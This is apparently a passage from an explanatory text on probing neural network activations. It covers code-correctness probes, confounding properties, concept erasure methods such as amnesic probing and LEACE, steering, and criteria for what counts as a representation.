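Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested a category with an obvious companion. He gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. The label was whether the model's first attempt then passed the task's tests, which happened for 40% of the tasks. A linear probe ranked a random success above a random failure with a probability of 0.881. (This score is called the AUC, and guessing gives 0.5.)

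Long prompts often describe hard tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore fitted each of the 2,560 activations as a linear function of prompt length, using only the training tasks, and subtracted the fitted values. A new probe trained on the residuals still reached an AUC of 0.842.

The subtraction removes only linear effects, so an activation that grows with the square of the length would still partly depend on length afterward. But he also trained three kinds of nonlinear model on length alone, and none scored above 0.657. Length in any form therefore seems to predict too little to explain the probe's success.

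Task difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation, and the study didn't adjust for it. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and a layer that encodes only how easy a problem looks would predict success without encoding anything about the code the model will write. A natural next step would be to add the tier as an input to both probes, as in conditional probing. The study also covers only one model, and AUC can't be converted into bits without the probe's probabilities.

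### Tests on shifted data

Researchers can also change how often the two properties occur together. Of the 10,000 photographs in the sky example, 4,500 show birds with sky, 500 show birds without sky, 500 show other things with sky, and 4,500 show other things without sky. Keeping 500 from each group leaves 2,000 photographs in which the background carries no information about the label. If a probe trained on the original mixture relies only on sky, it still gives its answers a probability of 90% but is right only half the time. Its loss is 1.74 bits, compared with the 1 bit it would get by ignoring the activations. A probe that relies on the birds themselves would keep its low loss.

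Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, ran such tests on finished programs. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for a direction in activation space that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. They fitted it on one collection of tasks, tested it on the same or another collection, and measured how often it picked the correct program out of four. The same method of computing the direction worked best on both test collections, but the best prompt and the best place to read the activations differed between them.

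They also tried closely matched negatives, which differ from the correct program only in a small planted error, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. Ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect programs also differ in style and variable names. The matched pairs didn't improve the direction. On one collection, it separated the planted errors from the originals very accurately, but this didn't carry over to ranking programs written by models. One possible reason is that matching the negatives, while removing some accompanying properties, can introduce others, such as a planted error looking odd in a way that a model's own mistakes don't.

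### Properties that are hard to separate

The more strongly two properties correlate, the fewer examples distinguish them. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and controlled how often particular values occurred together. Linear probes on two small language models identified the properties equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, but less well at higher correlations. The sky example has a correlation of 0.8. If two properties always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions.

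A probe trained to detect one property may also use another. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, even for a case that should favour the probe, where separate activations encode the two properties and the target property's activations are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof relies on the *margin*, the distance from a probe's decision boundary to the nearest training example.

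Suppose one unit is positive for every bird and negative for everything else, while another is positive for sky and negative otherwise.

| Photograph | How common | Bird unit | Sky unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird with sky | common | +1 | +1 |
| Bird without sky | rare | +3 | −1 |
| Other subject with sky | rare | −3 | +1 |
| Other subject without sky | common | −1 | −1 |

A probe that uses only the bird unit and a probe that sums the bird and sky units are both always right, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 1.41. When logistic regression can separate the training data perfectly, long training without regularisation brings it close to the probe with the largest margin. It therefore learns to give "sky" as much weight as "bird", although "sky" adds nothing to its accuracy.

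### Properties a network doesn't need

A network may not use a category even if one of its layers encodes exactly that category. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the networks choose an answer. They then probed the networks for tense, using ordinary sentences. For one architecture, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the network trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% accurate on the network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data.

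Much of this came from the networks' initial word vectors, which another system had learned from large amounts of text. With random initial vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. The past-tense data may have included mislabeled examples, since the sorting rules agreed with the standard tense labels only 89% of the time.

Ravichander and colleagues avoided this doubt with an artificial task. Networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the letter "c" was added at random to half of the strings. A probe still detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. It was less accurate on networks with smaller hidden layers, which suggests that spare capacity helps a network retain irrelevant details. These networks are small by current standards, but one clear case is enough to show that a network can encode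 a property without using it.

### Removing a property

To test for use, researchers can remove the property from the activations and observe what the rest of the network does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the activations so that the directions the probe relied on disappear.
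3. Repeat both steps on the projected activations until no new probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common label.
4. Feed the result to the rest of the network and measure how its output changes.

They applied this to BERT's final vectors, from which the model predicts each word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Without any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. (This is easier than it sounds, because the words were visible in the input.)

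| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct, random removal | Words correct, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
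| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Removing the part-of-speech directions does far more damage than random removal, which is good evidence that those directions matter for predicting words. The evidence for dependency labels is much weaker because the test removes 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and losing that many destroys almost everything, whichever they are.

Probes detected the starts and ends of phrases well, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers and no longer need it in the last. A null result therefore applies only to the layer and task tested. When they hid the words from BERT, removing phrase boundaries reduced accuracy slightly, by 0.8 and 1.5 points. They also found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe detected a property and how much removing that property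 reduced BERT's accuracy, though six properties are too few to establish this.

Kumar and colleagues object that removal repeats the probe's mistakes. In the example with the bird and sky units, the probe relies on the sum of the two. Removing that direction sets both units to zero for all the common photographs, which also erases their information about sky. The rare photographs move to (+2, −2) and (−2, +2), where the bird unit still identifies the birds. One round of removal has damaged the wrong property and left part of the right one, and another round would leave nothing. If the network's task were to recognise sky and it had never used the bird unit, its accuracy would still collapse, and a researcher could easily conclude that it had relied on "bird". Removing random directions is a poor control for this error, because in a large layer they would rarely affect the sky unit.

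In experiments on four data sets, Kumar and colleagues found that as the correlation grew, repeated removal destroyed more of the information the main task needed, until the classifier did no better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, so they gave the true labels back to the model, retrained its output step and checked whether its accuracy recovered. Accuracy rose to 97% for the 12 part-of-speech tags, but this retraining adds 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed, and it can also compensate for damage to other properties.

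LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the repeated probes with a formula. It gives every category the same mean activation vector while changing the activations as little as possible in average squared distance. No linear probe can then do better on those data than predicting the base rates, because its average scores are the same for every category and the loss is convex, as in the exclusive-or example. For 12 tags, LEACE needs to remove at most 11 directions, whereas the repeated probes removed 264.

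The guarantee covers only linear probes. In the exclusive-or example, the two categories already have the same mean, so LEACE would change nothing, although later layers could still compute the label. LEACE can also damage correlated properties. If sky usually accompanies birds, the sky unit has different means for the two categories, and LEACE has to change it. So does any method that prevents every linear probe from detecting "bird". One remedy is to compute the removal from data in which the two properties are unrelated, such as the 2,000 balanced photographs.

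If behaviour changes far more than it does after removing random directions, the network depends on either the property or a correlated property in the removed directions. If behaviour doesn't change, the network may not need the property at that point, or it may have another copy that the removal missed.

### Reading out and steering

In *steering*, researchers push the activations towards a property instead of removing it. A predictable effect on the output is harder to achieve than a good readout. Mueller and colleagues found that the features of sparse autoencoders mostly responded to only one property each, but steering one of these features often changed several properties of the output.

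Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared the two effects directly and found that success at steering a probe was a poor guide to success at steering the model. They gave language models 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each of which belongs to one of five traits, such as extraversion. They then set the units that respond most selectively to each trait to extreme values. This moved a probe's answer to the intended trait in up to about 80% of cases. The model's own answer moved in up to about 50%, and often to an untargeted trait. The intervention was broad, changing 30% of the units in a layer or in the whole model.

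Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, asked at which layer a model can use information that a probe can already read. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short programs whose output was a single digit. At each layer, they trained a linear probe for the digit. They also copied the activations at the last position into a new run that contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers produce an answer. On average, the probe first succeeded 10.7 layers before the model did, about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the gap was between 24% and 42% of depth.

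The gap may overstate the delay, because later layers in the original run can still use the program, which this test removes. Even so, the gap suggests that a linear probe can succeed at a layer well before the rest of the network can turn the same activations into an answer.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria that combine the two kinds of evidence to test whether activations represent a property.

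- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. A probe with a low enough cross-entropy on new data establishes this.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property for a particular input.

To test for use, she asks for an intervention that makes the property harder to read, leaves the activations otherwise unchanged and worsens the system's performance. Because nobody knows how the later layers read the property, the intervention must make predictions less certain for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. She suggests restricting these probes to linear ones, or to the smallest that perform equally well, but regards the full list as an open problem. Kumar and colleagues show that it is difficult to leave everything else unchanged.

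The third criterion serves to explain errors. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. For that explanation to make sense, the activations must be able to stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the three criteria to a small network that compares pairs of inputs. The paper describes a case where the network treats two different inputs as the same, which may help explain its wrong answer.

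*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts versions of the first two criteria but rejects the third. It argues that accuracy and inaccuracy don't explain success and failure by themselves, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success on a particular task. It also objects that tying representation to one task makes the resulting claims less general.

The third criterion is still useful for separating a category from properties that correlate with it. Suppose a network labels a photograph of an aeroplane "bird", and the relevant activations look just as they do for a real bird. They might stand for "bird" and be inaccurate here, or they might stand for "something in the sky" and be accurate, with the mistake coming later, when the network infers a bird from the sky. Correcting the activations might fix the answer in either case. A better test is to steer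 them in a photograph of something else and look at the network's other outputs. The activations probably stand for "bird" if "beak" and "feathers" become more likely, while "something in the sky" is the better description if "cloud" and "kite" do.
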